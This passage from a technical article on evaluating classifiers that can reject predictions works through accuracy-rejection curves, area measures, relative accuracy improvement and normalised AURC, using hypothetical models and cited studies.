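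On one of the artificial data sets, with 50 training samples, the radial SVM was about 87% accurate without rejection and the random forest 85%, but at 50% rejection the forest was ahead. At r = 0.5, the formula for the two sources of retained accuracy reduces to A(0.5) = 2A(0) − B(0.5), where B is the accuracy on the rejected half. To overcome its two-point deficit, the forest therefore had to be more than four points less accurate on its rejected half than the SVM was on its own. The forest made more errors overall, but its confidence score placed more of them in the rejected half.

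The linear methods behaved similarly on the same data. Linear discriminant analysis and the linear SVM began with equal accuracy, the SVM was more accurate between about 3% and 45% rejection, and discriminant analysis was more accurate after that. On another data set, with correlated features and a curved boundary between the classes, the two methods were equally accurate up to 18% rejection, and then the SVM was more accurate. The order of two methods at high rejection rates on one problem therefore does not predict their order on another.

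Nadeem and colleagues also used real measurements from 62 people in a colon cancer study, 77 in a lymphoid cancer study and 295 with breast cancer. They reported five crossing pairs for colon cancer, four for lymphoid cancer and none for breast cancer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they used tenfold cross-validation, so each colon cancer curve rests on about six test patients. Averaging 100 such curves smooths the plot but still relies on the same 62 patients.

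### Choosing between crossing curves

When curves diverge from a common start, one classifier is at least as good as the other at every rejection rate, so a user can choose it without knowing the rate. The rate affects only how much the choice matters. The user does have to know the rate when curves cross, because neither classifier is better at every rate. Nadeem and colleagues get the two cases the wrong way round. They advise choosing the classifier that outperforms the others when curves cross, and fixing the rejection rate before choosing the best classifier at that rate when curves diverge.

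Nadeem and colleagues seem to count the classifier that leads after the crossing as the winner. A laboratory that followed this advice to choose between the radial SVM and the random forest would pick the forest, and would lose up to two percentage points of accuracy if it then rejected very few samples. Elsewhere in the paper, they give a better rule, to read the plot vertically if the acceptable rejection rate is known and horizontally if the required accuracy is known. That rule works for every kind of curve, so the three categories aren't needed to choose a classifier.

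Curves also cross in more recent work. *Selective classification using a robust meta-learning approach* (2022) compares four methods on ImageNet, a large set of photographs in a thousand categories. Its new method leads by 0.9 to 1.3 percentage points at 40%, 50% and 80% coverage. It trails the best of the other methods by 0.1 points at 60% coverage and by 0.2 at full coverage. These last two gaps are too small to matter to most users, so the new method is a reasonable choice for anyone who plans to reject a fifth of the images or more. A crossing matters only if the curves are far apart at rejection rates someone might use.

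### Targets that some models cannot reach

Galil and colleagues tested 523 ready-made ImageNet classifiers. One of their measures, coverage under a *selective accuracy constraint* (SAC), is the horizontal reading expressed as coverage:

SAC(a) = the largest 1 − r for which A(r) ≥ a

Coverage at a target accuracy can reverse a ranking by accuracy or by area. EfficientNet-V2-XL had a better base accuracy and a better area than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a series of patches). Yet EfficientNet-V2-XL did not exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage, while ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded it at every coverage below 50%. Too many of EfficientNet-V2-XL's errors were among its most confident predictions. A threshold rejects the least confident predictions first, so it can't remove those errors without rejecting nearly everything else. A user who needs 96% accuracy therefore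 can't use EfficientNet-V2-XL with its current confidence score, though a different score might fix this.

At a constraint of 99%, only vision transformers achieved a coverage above 30%. Galil and colleagues illustrate the same point with two imaginary models for predicting share prices. One is right 95% of the time but has the same confidence in every prediction. The other is right only 40% of the time but always has higher confidence when it is right. For an investor who needs more than 95% accuracy, the first has a coverage of zero and the second 40%. The area favours the first, with an AUARC of 0.95 against 0.77. (They give 0.12 as the area under the second model's risk-coverage curve. A perfect ranking at 40% accuracy gives 0.23, which doesn't change the order.)

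On a finite test set, a model formally meets every target accuracy if its single most confident prediction is right, because accuracy is then 100% at the smallest possible coverage. Model A reaches 100% by answering three questions out of ten, but a classifier with the same base accuracy and an uninformative confidence score would get its three most confident answers right about a third of the time. An evaluator should therefore set a minimum number of answers before accepting that a model meets a target. If the model fails to meet the target under that rule, the evaluator should report a coverage of zero, because leaving failures out of an average would make the method look better than it is.

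SAC, like any point on the curve, depends on both base accuracy and ranking quality. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) pairs a large classifier with a smaller one and finds that the pair covers more inputs at 98% accuracy than the large classifier alone. To separate the two effects, it also tests a version that keeps the large classifier's answers and uses the small one only to improve the confidence score. This version does almost as well, so most of the extra coverage comes from better ranking.

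Stricter accuracy targets can also change how models rank. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) paired 41 language models with assessors, separate programs that predict from a question alone whether the model will answer it correctly. It measured the share of questions each pair could answer with error rates of at most 20%, 10% and 5%. The most accurate model was right on 75% of the questions, and the best pairs covered a good share of them at the 20% limit. Coverage fell sharply at 10%, and at limits below 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. Two of the curves shown cross between the 20% and 10% limits. The ranking of the pairs changed from one limit to another, so an evaluator who tests only a lenient target may choose the wrong system for a strict one.

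### Measuring a single operating point

Some systems don't have a curve to read. A classifier trained to reject may need retraining for every new rejection rate. Others label a whole satellite image at once, using neighbouring pixels as context, and have to repeat a lengthy computation for each rate. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, therefore proposed three measures that need only one operating point.

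*Non-rejected accuracy* is the retained accuracy A(r). *Classification quality*, Q, is the fraction of all inputs that the system handles correctly, either by answering them correctly or by rejecting a prediction that would have been wrong:

Q(r) = (right answers kept + wrong answers rejected) / n = 2(1 − r) · A(r) + r − A(0)

*Rejection quality*, φ, compares the ratio of wrong to right predictions among the rejected inputs with the same ratio in the whole test set:

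φ(r) = (wrong rejected / right rejected) / (all wrong / all right)

At 30% rejection, Model A keeps six right answers and one wrong one, and rejects two wrong answers and one right one. Its non-rejected accuracy is 6/7, or 0.857. Its classification quality is (6 + 2)/10, or 0.8. Its rejection quality is (2/1)/(3/7), or 4.67. This means Model A is 4.67 times as likely to reject an error as a right answer, since it rejects two of its three errors and one of its seven right answers.

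| Measure | Model A, r = 0.3 | Rival, r = 0.3 | Model A, r = 0.5 | Rival, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-rejected accuracy | 0.857 | 0.714 | 0.800 | 1 |
| Classification quality | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Rejection quality | 4.67 | 3.00 | 1.56 | 6.00 |

Model A scores better on all three measures at 30% rejection and the rival scores better at 50%, so the measures don't remove the problem of crossing curves. Each also has its own weakness. Non-rejected accuracy doesn't account for how many correct answers the system rejected. Rejection quality is infinite when the system has rejected only errors, so Model A looks perfect at 10% rejection even though two of its three errors remain.

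Model A's classification quality, Q, is highest, at 0.8, when it rejects either 10% or 30%, and falls to 0.6 at 70%, where retained accuracy has reached 100%. Choosing the rejection rate with the highest Q involves an assumption about the cost of a rejection relative to an error. Suppose an error costs 1 and a rejection costs ρ, whether or not the prediction would have been correct. Condessa and colleagues show that the setting with the higher Q is guaranteed to have the lower total cost only if ρ is one half. More generally, raising the rejection rate lowers the total cost if ρ is less than the number of errors removed per extra rejection.

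If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a rejection as ρ, raising Model A's rejection rate from 10% to 30% removes one error with two more rejections, which reduces the total loss if ρ is below 0.5. Going on to 70% removes the last error with four more rejections, which reduces the loss only if ρ is below 0.25. The same calculation can help choose between models whose curves cross. On the ten test cases, the rival's loss at 50% rejection is 5ρ, while Model A's is 2 + ρ at 10%, 1 + 3ρ at 30% and 7ρ at 70%. If each model uses whichever of these rates minimizes its loss, the rival is better when ρ is below 0.5, and Model A is better when ρ is above 0.5.

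Two ways of rejecting predictions from the same classifier can sometimes be ranked without knowing the exact costs of rejections and errors. Condessa and colleagues list three such cases, assuming only that a rejection never costs more than an error. If both reject the same number of predictions, the better one keeps more correct predictions. If both keep the same number of correct predictions, the better one rejects more, because the extra rejections are all errors. If both keep the same number of errors, the better one rejects fewer.

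### What the area averages over

Nadeem and colleagues suggested the area under the curve as a topic for future work, and many researchers have since adopted it. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared eight confidence scores on 14 data sets and found that the best score could depend on the rejection rate. Because this made naming a winner subjective, they used the area to get a single number for each score.

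The area makes the comparison repeatable by fixing how much each rejection rate counts, which is otherwise a subjective choice. Franc and colleagues show that the area under a risk-coverage curve is the expected selective risk when the required coverage is drawn uniformly at random. This assumes a user who is as likely to reject 95% of the inputs as 5%. Half the weight falls on rejection rates above 50%, and four fifths falls on rates above 20%, the highest rate that Fumera and colleagues thought worth plotting. The area also gives the accuracy of the last remaining prediction the same weight as the accuracy of the whole test set.

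The effect on individual errors is larger than these fractions suggest. An error in position j, counting from the most confident, lowers accuracy by 1/k at every point where k predictions remain and it is one of them. Its total cost to the AUARC is

(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n) / n

Model A's AUARC is 0.153 below a perfect score of 1. The error in fourth place accounts for 0.110 of this, the one in eighth place for 0.034 and the one in tenth place for 0.010. On a large test set of n cases, an error at rank j lowers the area by about ln(n/j)/n, so an error at the boundary of the most confident 1% lowers it about 44 times as much as one at the boundary of the least confident 10%. A clinic that rejects 20% of cases would keep the first error and reject the second. It would also keep an error in the middle of the ranking, but the one at the 1% boundary lowers the area nearly seven times as much.

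Such differences can decide a comparison. On a data set of 148 lymphography records, Detavernier and De Bock measured areas of 0.9507 for the best score and 0.9486 for the next best. They used about 59 of the records for testing. If only one of the eighth and ninth most confident predictions were correct, swapping the two would change the area by 1/(8 × 59), or 0.0021, which equals the gap between the two scores. The swap would change accuracy only at a rejection rate of about 86%.

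### Restricting the area to a usable range

If a user knows roughly how much a system will reject, the evaluator can average the curve over that range alone. Galil and colleagues give the formula for error rates. For a set C of coverages that matter, it is

AURC over C = (sum of the selective risks at the coverages in C) / (number of coverages in C)

Replacing each selective risk with A(r) gives the matching area for an accuracy-rejection curve. The table applies it to Model A and its rival.

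| Rejection rates averaged | Model A | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 0.771 | 0.652 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.794 | 0.944 |
| 0 to 0.9 | 0.847 | 0.844 |

The full areas are nearly tied because Model A's large advantage at low rejection rates and the rival's large advantage in the middle almost cancel, and both models are perfect at three points. The restricted areas distinguish the two models. They also treat errors more sensibly. If the range runs from zero to 20%, every error among the most confident 80% lowers the area by the same amount, because the system would never reject those predictions and their order makes no difference to the user.

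The range has to be fixed before anyone sees the curves, because choosing it afterwards can often decide which model comes out ahead. Areas over different ranges are also not comparable. With a perfect ranking, Model A's area would be 0.935 over the full curve but 0.838 between rejection rates of zero and 30%, because some errors have not yet been rejected over most of that range.

Even over a well-chosen range of rejection rates, average accuracy gives each rate equal weight, although the classifier answers fewer cases at higher rates. Suppose a clinic receives ten cases a day, and its staff can review two of them on half the days and five on the others. Averaging the two accuracies gives 77.5% for Model A and 81.3% for the rival. The classifier answers eight cases on the first kind of day and five on the second. Over one day of each kind, each classifier gives 13 answers, of which ten are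 right. To limit the total number of wrong answers, the evaluator should add up the right and wrong answers across the expected workload before dividing.

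## Computing relative accuracy improvement and testing what it separates

Suppose a classifier, Model B, makes ten test predictions, and only the fifth most confident is wrong. Its AUARC of 0.915 suggests that it is a better selective classifier than Model A, whose AUARC is 0.847, even though rejection at first makes Model B less accurate. Its five least confident predictions are all correct, so rejecting them lowers its accuracy from 90% to 80%. Accuracy rises again only when the sixth rejection removes the error.

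The *failure AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the ranking directly. It is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one, so a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. Model A has seven correct predictions and three wrong ones, which form 21 correct-wrong pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so Model A's failure AUROC is 0.76. Only four of Model B's nine correct predictions have higher confidence than its one wrong prediction, so its failure AUROC is 0.44, slightly worse than random.

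Model B has the larger area because its curve starts higher. Its base accuracy is 90%, so even random rejection would give it an expected area of 0.900, which is more than Model A achieves with a useful score. Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier work showing that the area favours models that are accurate at full coverage.

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, found the same pattern in language models that answer questions about sound recordings. One of their confidence scores comes from asking the model whether its own answer is correct. They used it with a model called Audio Flamingo 3 on two benchmarks:

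| Benchmark | Base accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for imagined sounds | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| AQUA-Bench, on unanswerable questions | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.40 |

The score detects errors far better on AQUA-Bench, but the area under the curve there is less than half as large. Kuan and colleagues report each area with the base accuracy so that readers can see how much rejection improves accuracy.

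A model can also have a good area under its curve when rejection adds almost nothing to accuracy. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* reports an AURC of 0.0662 and treats it as evidence that rejection makes the model's predictions more reliable. The model's base accuracy is 93.33%, so random rejection would give an AURC of about 0.0667. Averaged over the whole curve, rejecting the least confident predictions therefore improves accuracy by only about 0.05 percentage points. The gain is larger at some rejection rates, with accuracy of at least 95% when the model keeps its most confident 70% of predictions.

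### The definition

Relative accuracy improvement, or RAI, is the change in accuracy due to rejection, divided by base accuracy:

RAI(r) = (A(r) − A(0)) / A(0) = A(r) / A(0) − 1

At 30% rejection, Models A and B both have a retained accuracy of 6/7, or 0.857. Model A started at 0.700, so its RAI is 0.157/0.700, or +22.4%. Model B started at 0.900, so its RAI is −0.043/0.900, or −4.8%. An evaluator can convert an accuracy-rejection curve to RAI by dividing the accuracy at each point by A(0) and subtracting 1.

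| Rejection rate | Model A, A(r) | Model A, RAI | Model B, A(r) | Model B, RAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.778 | +11.1% | 0.889 | −1.2% |
| 0.2 | 0.750 | +7.1% | 0.875 | −2.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.857 | +22.4% | 0.857 | −4.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | +19.0% | 0.833 | −7.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | +14.3% | 0.800 | −11.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | +7.1% | 1 | +11.1% |
| 0.7 and above | 1 | +42.9% | 1 | +11.1% |

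Every RAI curve starts at zero, so a classifier's accuracy before it rejects anything doesn't raise its curve. The curve rises above zero only if the predictions the classifier keeps are more accurate than its predictions overall. Random rejection doesn't change accuracy on average, so an uninformative score has an expected RAI of zero.

Both accuracies have to come from the same test predictions. If an evaluator takes A(0) from a published result on another test set, the RAI will include the difference in difficulty between the two sets.

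The average RAI over all rejection rates is AUARC/A(0) − 1, which is 21.0% for Model A and 1.7% for Model B. Model B's average is positive even though its failure AUROC is below 0.5. Errors near the top of the ranking reduce the area most, and Model B's four most confident predictions are all correct. An average RAI slightly above zero is therefore weak evidence of a useful ranking.

### What the subtraction and the division each do

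Subtracting A(0) makes the curves start at zero, even without dividing by A(0). Like the relative improvement, the simple difference A(r) − A(0) has an expected value of zero under random rejection. At 30% rejection, the difference is +15.7 percentage points for Model A and −4.3 for Model B.

Dividing by base accuracy expresses the gain as a proportion of that accuracy. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 90% to 95% are both five percentage points, but the first has an RAI of 10% and the second 5.6%. Whether this makes the comparison fairer depends on how base accuracy limits the possible gain.

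Dividing by A(0) can change a ranking only when base accuracies differ. When several confidence scores are compared for one classifier, A(0) is the same for all of them, so retained accuracy, the simple difference and RAI put them in the same order. For example, Kuan and colleagues also ranked Audio Flamingo 3's answers about imagined sounds by entropy, adjusted for answer length. This raised the area from 0.83 to 0.92. Base accuracy was 0.80 in both cases, so the average RAI rose from about 4% to 15%, and entropy scored higher on both measures.

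### Similar measures in published work

Relative accuracy improvement does not seem to have a founding paper or an agreed name. Researchers report several related quantities, so readers have to check which one a stated improvement refers to.

One close relative comes from Yong and Brintrup (2022), in *Bayesian autoencoders with uncertainty quantification*, who studied neural networks that detect anomalies, for instance in data from factory equipment. They average the accuracies along the curve, weighting each one by the fraction of predictions kept, and subtract the accuracy without rejection. They call the result *Gain* and note that it can be negative if the uncertainty score is poor. It differs from RAI in three ways:

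- It is a simple difference, with no division by base accuracy.
- It combines all the rejection rates into one number, and low rates count most.
- Yong and Brintrup use the geometric mean of the accuracy on anomalies and the accuracy on normal cases, because anomalies are rare.

With ordinary accuracy, Gain is 10 percentage points for Model A and −0.9 for Model B. The unweighted average gave Model B a small positive result, so the choice of weights can determine whether a score appears to help or harm.

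Other papers report the simple difference at each rejection rate. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) studies language models that can give up partway through their reasoning. It plots the improvement in reward over never abstaining, for abstention rates from 2% to 98%. *An interpretable machine learning system for colorectal cancer diagnosis from pathology slides* reports that 4% rejection raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to about 95%.

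Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *A Bayesian Hybrid Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Method for Large Language Models* that rejecting the most uncertain 10% of news articles improves accuracy by approximately 3%, which could mean three percentage points or 3% of the base accuracy. The ambiguity makes little difference here because their model was 95.0% accurate without rejection, so the two readings give 98.0% and 97.9%. For a classifier with a base accuracy of 50%, they would give 53% and 51.5%.

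Chai and colleagues also report that rejecting 10% of drug reviews reduced the mean squared error of predicted satisfaction scores by 18.45%. This reduction is relative to the original error. Measured the same way, the fall in the news error rate from 5% to about 2% is a reduction of about 60%, so the figures don't show that rejection helped more with drug reviews than with news.

This is the *relative error reduction*, the fall in the error rate as a fraction of the error rate without rejection:

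Relative error reduction = (A(r) − A(0)) / (1 − A(0))

Relative error reduction has the same numerator as RAI but divides it by the classifier's initial error rate instead of its initial accuracy. For Model A at 30% rejection, the error rate falls from 30% to 14.3%, a relative reduction of 52.4%. Model B's rises from 10% to 14.3%, a relative reduction of −42.9%. Multiplying RAI by A(0)/(1 − A(0)) gives the relative error reduction.

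### RAI as a lift in keeping right answers

RAI has a simple interpretation in terms of how many right answers the system keeps. Retained accuracy is the probability that a prediction is correct, given that the system kept it. By Bayes' rule,

A(r) = P(correct | kept) = P(kept | correct) · P(correct) / P(kept)

P(correct) is the base accuracy, A(0), and P(kept) is the coverage, 1 − r. Dividing both sides by A(0) gives

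A(r) / A(0) = P(kept | correct) / (1 − r)

The left side is 1 + RAI. The right side divides the fraction of right answers the system keeps by the fraction of all answers it keeps. Marketers and data analysts call this kind of ratio a *lift*. At 30% rejection, Model A keeps six of its seven right answers, or 85.7%, and 70% of all its answers. Its lift is 0.857/0.7 = 1.224, so its RAI is 22.4%. Model B keeps six of its nine right answers, or 66.7%, so its lift is 0.952 and its RAI is −4.8%.

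Applied to errors, the same argument gives

Relative error reduction = 1 − P(kept | wrong) / (1 − r)

RAI therefore measures how well the system keeps its correct answers, while relative error reduction measures how well it rejects its incorrect ones. The two can differ considerably for a very accurate classifier.

Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, tested a model that sorts brain scans into three kinds of tumour and a category for no tumour. It was right on 966 of 1,000 images. The system withheld a prediction if its top probability was below 0.6 or its entropy was above 1.0. This rejected 18 predictions, of which 12 were wrong, and left 960 right answers out of 982. Accuracy rose from 96.60% to 97.76%. This one result can be reported in three ways:

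| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple difference | 97.76% − 96.60% | +1.16 points |
| RAI | (960/966) / 0.982 − 1 | +1.2% |
| Relative error reduction | 1 − (22/34) / 0.982 | 34.1% |

The system kept 98.2% of its predictions, so its RAI could be at most 1.8%. Even keeping every right answer would have multiplied accuracy by only 1/0.982. The RAI of 1.2% is about two thirds of that maximum, so the score selected errors fairly well.

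The estimate is uncertain, however, because it depends on 18 rejected images. Alshamlan gives a 95% interval of 42% to 88% for the share of the maximum that the system achieved. The records do not show which images Alshamlan used to choose the two thresholds. If Alshamlan used the test images, the result is too optimistic.

The rejected predictions provide another way to calculate RAI. If B(r) is the accuracy the classifier would have had on them, the earlier formula for retained accuracy becomes

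RAI(r) = [r / (1 − r)] · [1 − B(r) / A(0)]

RAI is therefore positive exactly when B(r) is below A(0). *Knowing When to Quit* checks this directly by plotting the fraction of abstentions that would have been wrong answers and comparing it with the base error rate.

### The ceiling

The highest possible RAI follows from the oracle curve, min(1, A(0)/(1 − r)). Dividing by A(0) and subtracting 1 gives

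maximum RAI = the smaller of r / (1 − r) and (1 − A(0)) / A(0)

The first limit applies up to a rejection rate of 1 − A(0), where a perfect ranking has rejected every error. Up to that rate, the system keeps all its correct answers, so its lift is 1/(1 − r) whatever its base accuracy. The second limit applies at higher rejection rates.

| Base accuracy | Maximum RAI at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.2 | At r = 0.3 |
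|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 11.1% | 25.0% | 42.9% |
| 0.70 | 11.1% | 25.0% | 42.9% |
| 0.90 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Dividing by base accuracy gives two classifiers the same maximum RAI, as long as the rejection rate is no higher than either classifier's error rate. At 10% rejection, accuracy can rise by at most 6.7 points for a classifier with a base accuracy of 60% and at most 10 points for one at 90%, but the maximum RAI is 11.1% for both.

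At higher rejection rates, the division makes the two classifiers' maximum scores more unequal. At 40% rejection, the simple difference can be at most 40 points for the first classifier and 10 for the second, a ratio of four to one. The maximum RAIs are 66.7% and 11.1%, a ratio of six to one. Models A and B, for example, are both perfect on the answers they keep at 70% rejection, so neither could do better at that rate, yet Model A's RAI is 42.9% and Model B's is 11.1%.

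The ceiling can also make a large improvement in an accurate classifier look small. The colorectal cancer system's base accuracy was about 93.5%, so its RAI could never exceed about 7%. Its accuracy was 97.27% at 16% rejection and 99.48% at 50%. Between those points, RAI rose only from about 4.0% to 6.4%, while errors fell from about 27 in every 1,000 answers to about five. RAI does not help much in deciding whether that reduction justifies sending pathologists half the slides, because the decision depends on their workload. The researchers left out rejection results for another data set because two of their main algorithms were already around 100% accurate on it. Even a perfect confidence score would have had an RAI near zero for those algorithms.

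There is a lower limit too. The worst possible ranking rejects only right answers, so B(r) is 1 and RAI is

minimum RAI = −[r / (1 − r)] · [(1 − A(0)) / A(0)]

until the right answers run out, at r = A(0), after which it is −100%. At 30% rejection, the minimum is −18.4% for Model A's base accuracy and −4.8% for Model B's. Model B's RAI of −4.8% sounds like a minor loss, but it is the worst result possible at that rejection rate, because all three rejected predictions were right.

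On a large test set, the average RAI over the whole curve can be at most −ln A(0), because the oracle area is A(0) · (1 − ln A(0)). In Kuan and colleagues' results, Audio Flamingo 3's average RAI is about 120% on AQUA-Bench, where the maximum is 171%, and 4% on the questions about imagined sounds, where the maximum is 22%. The score is better on AQUA-Bench, but the ratio of about thirty to one greatly exaggerates the difference.

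Similar limits affect relative improvements in other fields. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) compares ways of showing which parts of an image influenced a classifier. It uses relative differences to average results from tests whose scores differ greatly in size. It notes that a relative improvement can't exceed (1 − reference)/reference. When reference scores are close to 1, it therefore divides gains by 1 − reference and losses by the reference. For retained accuracy, this rule gives relative error reduction for gains and RAI for losses. At 30% rejection, Model A would score +52.4% and Model B −4.8%. The rule keeps every result between −100% and +100%, but it uses different scales for gains and losses.

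### Equal ranking quality, different base accuracy

If RAI separated the confidence score from the classifier, two models with equally good rankings would have the same RAI. Two hypothetical models with base accuracies of 60% and 90% provide a test. In both, the confidence score s runs from 0 to 1, with probability density 2s for correct predictions and 2(1 − s) for wrong ones, so correct predictions tend to score higher. A random correct prediction outranks a random wrong one with probability 5/6, so both models have a failure AUROC of 0.833.

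A threshold t rejects t² of the correct predictions and 2t − t² of the wrong ones. The overall rejection rate is therefore

r = A(0) · t² + (1 − A(0)) · (2t − t²)

Rejecting 20% of predictions requires a threshold of 0.236 for the 60% model and 0.390 for the 90% model. Out of 1,000 predictions, the 60% model then rejects 167 wrong ones and 33 right ones. The 90% model makes only 100 wrong predictions, and it rejects 63 of them along with 137 right ones.

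| Measure | 60% model, r = 0.1 | 90% model, r = 0.1 | 60% model, r = 0.2 | 90% model, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained accuracy | 65.7% | 93.8% | 70.8% | 95.4% |
| Simple difference | 5.7 points | 3.8 points | 10.8 points | 5.4 points |
| RAI | 9.5% | 4.2% | 18.0% | 5.9% |
| Relative error reduction | 14.2% | 37.5% | 27.1% | 53.5% |

At 20% rejection, the 60% model's RAI is three times the 90% model's, but its relative error reduction is half as large. The two models' scores rank right predictions above wrong ones equally well, so this disagreement comes entirely from the base accuracies. A researcher could choose the denominator to make either model appear to benefit more from rejection.

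The ceiling doesn't fully explain this difference. At 10% rejection, both models have the same maximum RAI of 11.1%, yet the 60% model scores 9.5% and the 90% model scores 4.2%. The 60% model scores higher because it has more errors to reject. Per 1,000 inputs, its 100 least confident predictions include 91 wrong and 9 right, while the 90% model's include 44 wrong and 56 right. The formula for the lift doesn't contain A(0), but base accuracy still affects the fraction of right answers a system can keep at a given rejection rate.

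RAI can be higher for the model with the worse ranking. Suppose the 60% model has a weaker confidence score, with densities of 0.4 + 1.2s for correct predictions and 1.6 − 1.2s for wrong ones, which lowers its failure AUROC to 0.70. At 20% rejection, its RAI is 10.3%, compared with 5.9% for the 90% model with the better score. Relative error reduction can also be higher for the worse ranking, but when it belongs to the more accurate model. If the 90% model has the weaker score instead, its error rate falls by 28.4%, slightly more than the 27.1% for the 60% model with the better score.

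### How much dependence on base accuracy remains

For the weighted average that Yong and Brintrup use, it is possible to state exactly how base accuracy enters. If the evaluator uses ordinary accuracy and includes every rejection rate, then on a large test set

Gain = 2 · A(0) · (1 − A(0)) · (failure AUROC − 0.5)

This works because a correct prediction in position i, counting from the most confident, stays in for n − i + 1 of the points on the curve. Weighting each point by the number of predictions kept makes the total depend only on the sum of these positions, which also determines the failure AUROC. (For n predictions, the exact result is n/(n + 1) times this formula. Model A's ten predictions give 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.262 × 10/11, or 0.10, as before.)

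Dividing Gain by A(0), as RAI does at each point, leaves 2 · (1 − A(0)) · (failure AUROC − 0.5), which is still proportional to the base error rate. For the 60% and 90% models with equal rankings, this gives 26.7% and 6.7%, so the less accurate model scores four times as high. Dividing by 1 − A(0) instead leaves a factor of A(0), which gives 40% and 60% and favours the more accurate model. Neither division isolates the ranking, and RAI favours inaccurate classifiers where an ordinary curve favours accurate ones.

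The sign of RAI is more reliable than its size. Apart from chance variation in the test set, a positive value at a given rejection rate means the system has rejected predictions less accurate than its average, whatever the base accuracy. Comparing sizes is reasonable when base accuracies are close. Under the weighted-average formula, two models with the same failure AUROC and base accuracies of 70% and 72% would have values that differ by only about 7% of the larger one, while at 90% and 95% the difference would be half of the larger one.

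### When to report it

RAI is useful for describing how much a score improves a particular classifier, especially one that makes many errors. When base accuracy is above about 90%, relative error reduction is usually more informative, because RAI is confined to a narrow range. Retained accuracy is the right measure for choosing which system to deploy at a fixed rejection rate. For example, Models A and B are equally accurate on the cases they answer at 30%, 40% and 50% rejection, so a clinic choosing between them at those rates would gain nothing from Model A's higher RAI.

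An RAI should always appear beside A(0) and the rejection rate. An RAI of 5% could mean that accuracy rose from 60% to 63%, which removes 7.5% of the error rate, or from 95% to 99.75%, which removes 95% of it. The rejection rate limits how large the RAI can be. For a classifier that starts at 60% accuracy, an RAI of 5% is almost half the maximum at 10% rejection, but only a fifth of the maximum at 20%. Alshamlan complains that medical imaging papers often give accuracy before and after rejection without the coverage, which makes the improvement impossible to judge.

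A reader who knows RAI, A(0) and the rejection rate r can calculate the fraction of inputs with each of four outcomes. The fraction that the system answers correctly is (1 − r) · A(0) · (1 + RAI). Subtracting this from A(0) gives the right answers it rejected, and subtracting it from 1 − r gives the errors it kept. The remaining inputs are the errors it rejected. Condessa and colleagues proved that retained accuracy, classification quality and the rejection rate together determine the same four fractions. Given the rejection rate, a reader can compute the first two of these measures from RAI and A(0).

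Averaging RAI over several data sets gives the most weight to those where the classifier is least accurate. Audio Flamingo 3 has an RAI of 120% on a benchmark where it is right 18% of the time and 4% on another, so nearly all of its 62% mean comes from the first. A table with A(0), A(r) and RAI for each data set avoids this problem.

The calculation also assumes that rejection leaves the remaining answers unchanged. Training a language model to abstain can break this assumption by changing its other answers. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) separates the effect of abstaining from the effect of changed answers. It starts with the original model's errors, subtracts the net number that training corrects, and then subtracts the wrong answers that the system withholds. In one comparison on trivia questions, a system using an improved confidence score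 and a model trained with a method called TruthRL both answered 72.7% of the questions. They also matched in the share of abstentions that replaced wrong answers. The trained model still had a lower error rate because it had become better at answering. Dividing its retained accuracy by the original model's A(0) would give an RAI that counts this improvement as a gain from rejection.

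## Choosing among other normalised measures

Relative accuracy improvement accounts for a classifier's starting point by dividing by its base accuracy. Several other measures instead compare the classifier's curve with the random and oracle curves. These measures give conflicting results for Models A and B, including on whether Model B's confidence score is better than random, mostly because some divide the errors that remain after rejection by the number of answers kept and others divide them by the number of inputs.

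### Excess and normalised AURC

AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk (errors divided by answers kept) against coverage. It equals 1 − AUARC, which gives 0.153 for Model A and 0.085 for Model B, and lower is better. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, explain why AURC values are hard to compare across classifiers. An AURC of 0.05 could come from a worthless confidence score on a classifier with 95% accuracy, or from a perfect confidence score on a classifier with about 70% accuracy.

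*Excess AURC*, which Geifman and colleagues proposed in 2019, subtracts the area that a perfect ranking would have:

Excess AURC = AURC − oracle AURC

Excess AURC is 0.153 − 0.065 = 0.088 for Model A and 0.085 − 0.010 = 0.075 for Model B. A perfect score always has an excess AURC of zero, but the value for a random score depends on base accuracy, and is 0.235 for Model A and 0.090 for Model B. Model B therefore has the lower, and so better, excess AURC even though it is much closer to random. On a large test set, a random score has an excess AURC of −A(0) · ln A(0), which is 0.306 at 60% base accuracy and 0.095 at 90%. Galil and colleagues also found that excess AURC still depended strongly on accuracy, and suggested failure AUROC instead.

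Cattelan and Silva kept the excess AURC and divided it by that distance. The AURC of the random curve is the error rate, 1 − A(0), so

Normalised AURC = (AURC − oracle AURC) / (1 − A(0) − oracle AURC)

The normalised AURC is 0 for a perfect score and 1 for a worthless one, at any base accuracy. It is 0.38 for Model A and 0.83 for Model B. Subtracting these values from 1 gives the share of the possible gain in area that each model's score achieves, which is 62% for Model A and 17% for Model B. Dividing the average RAI by its ceiling gives the same shares, because A(0) cancels.

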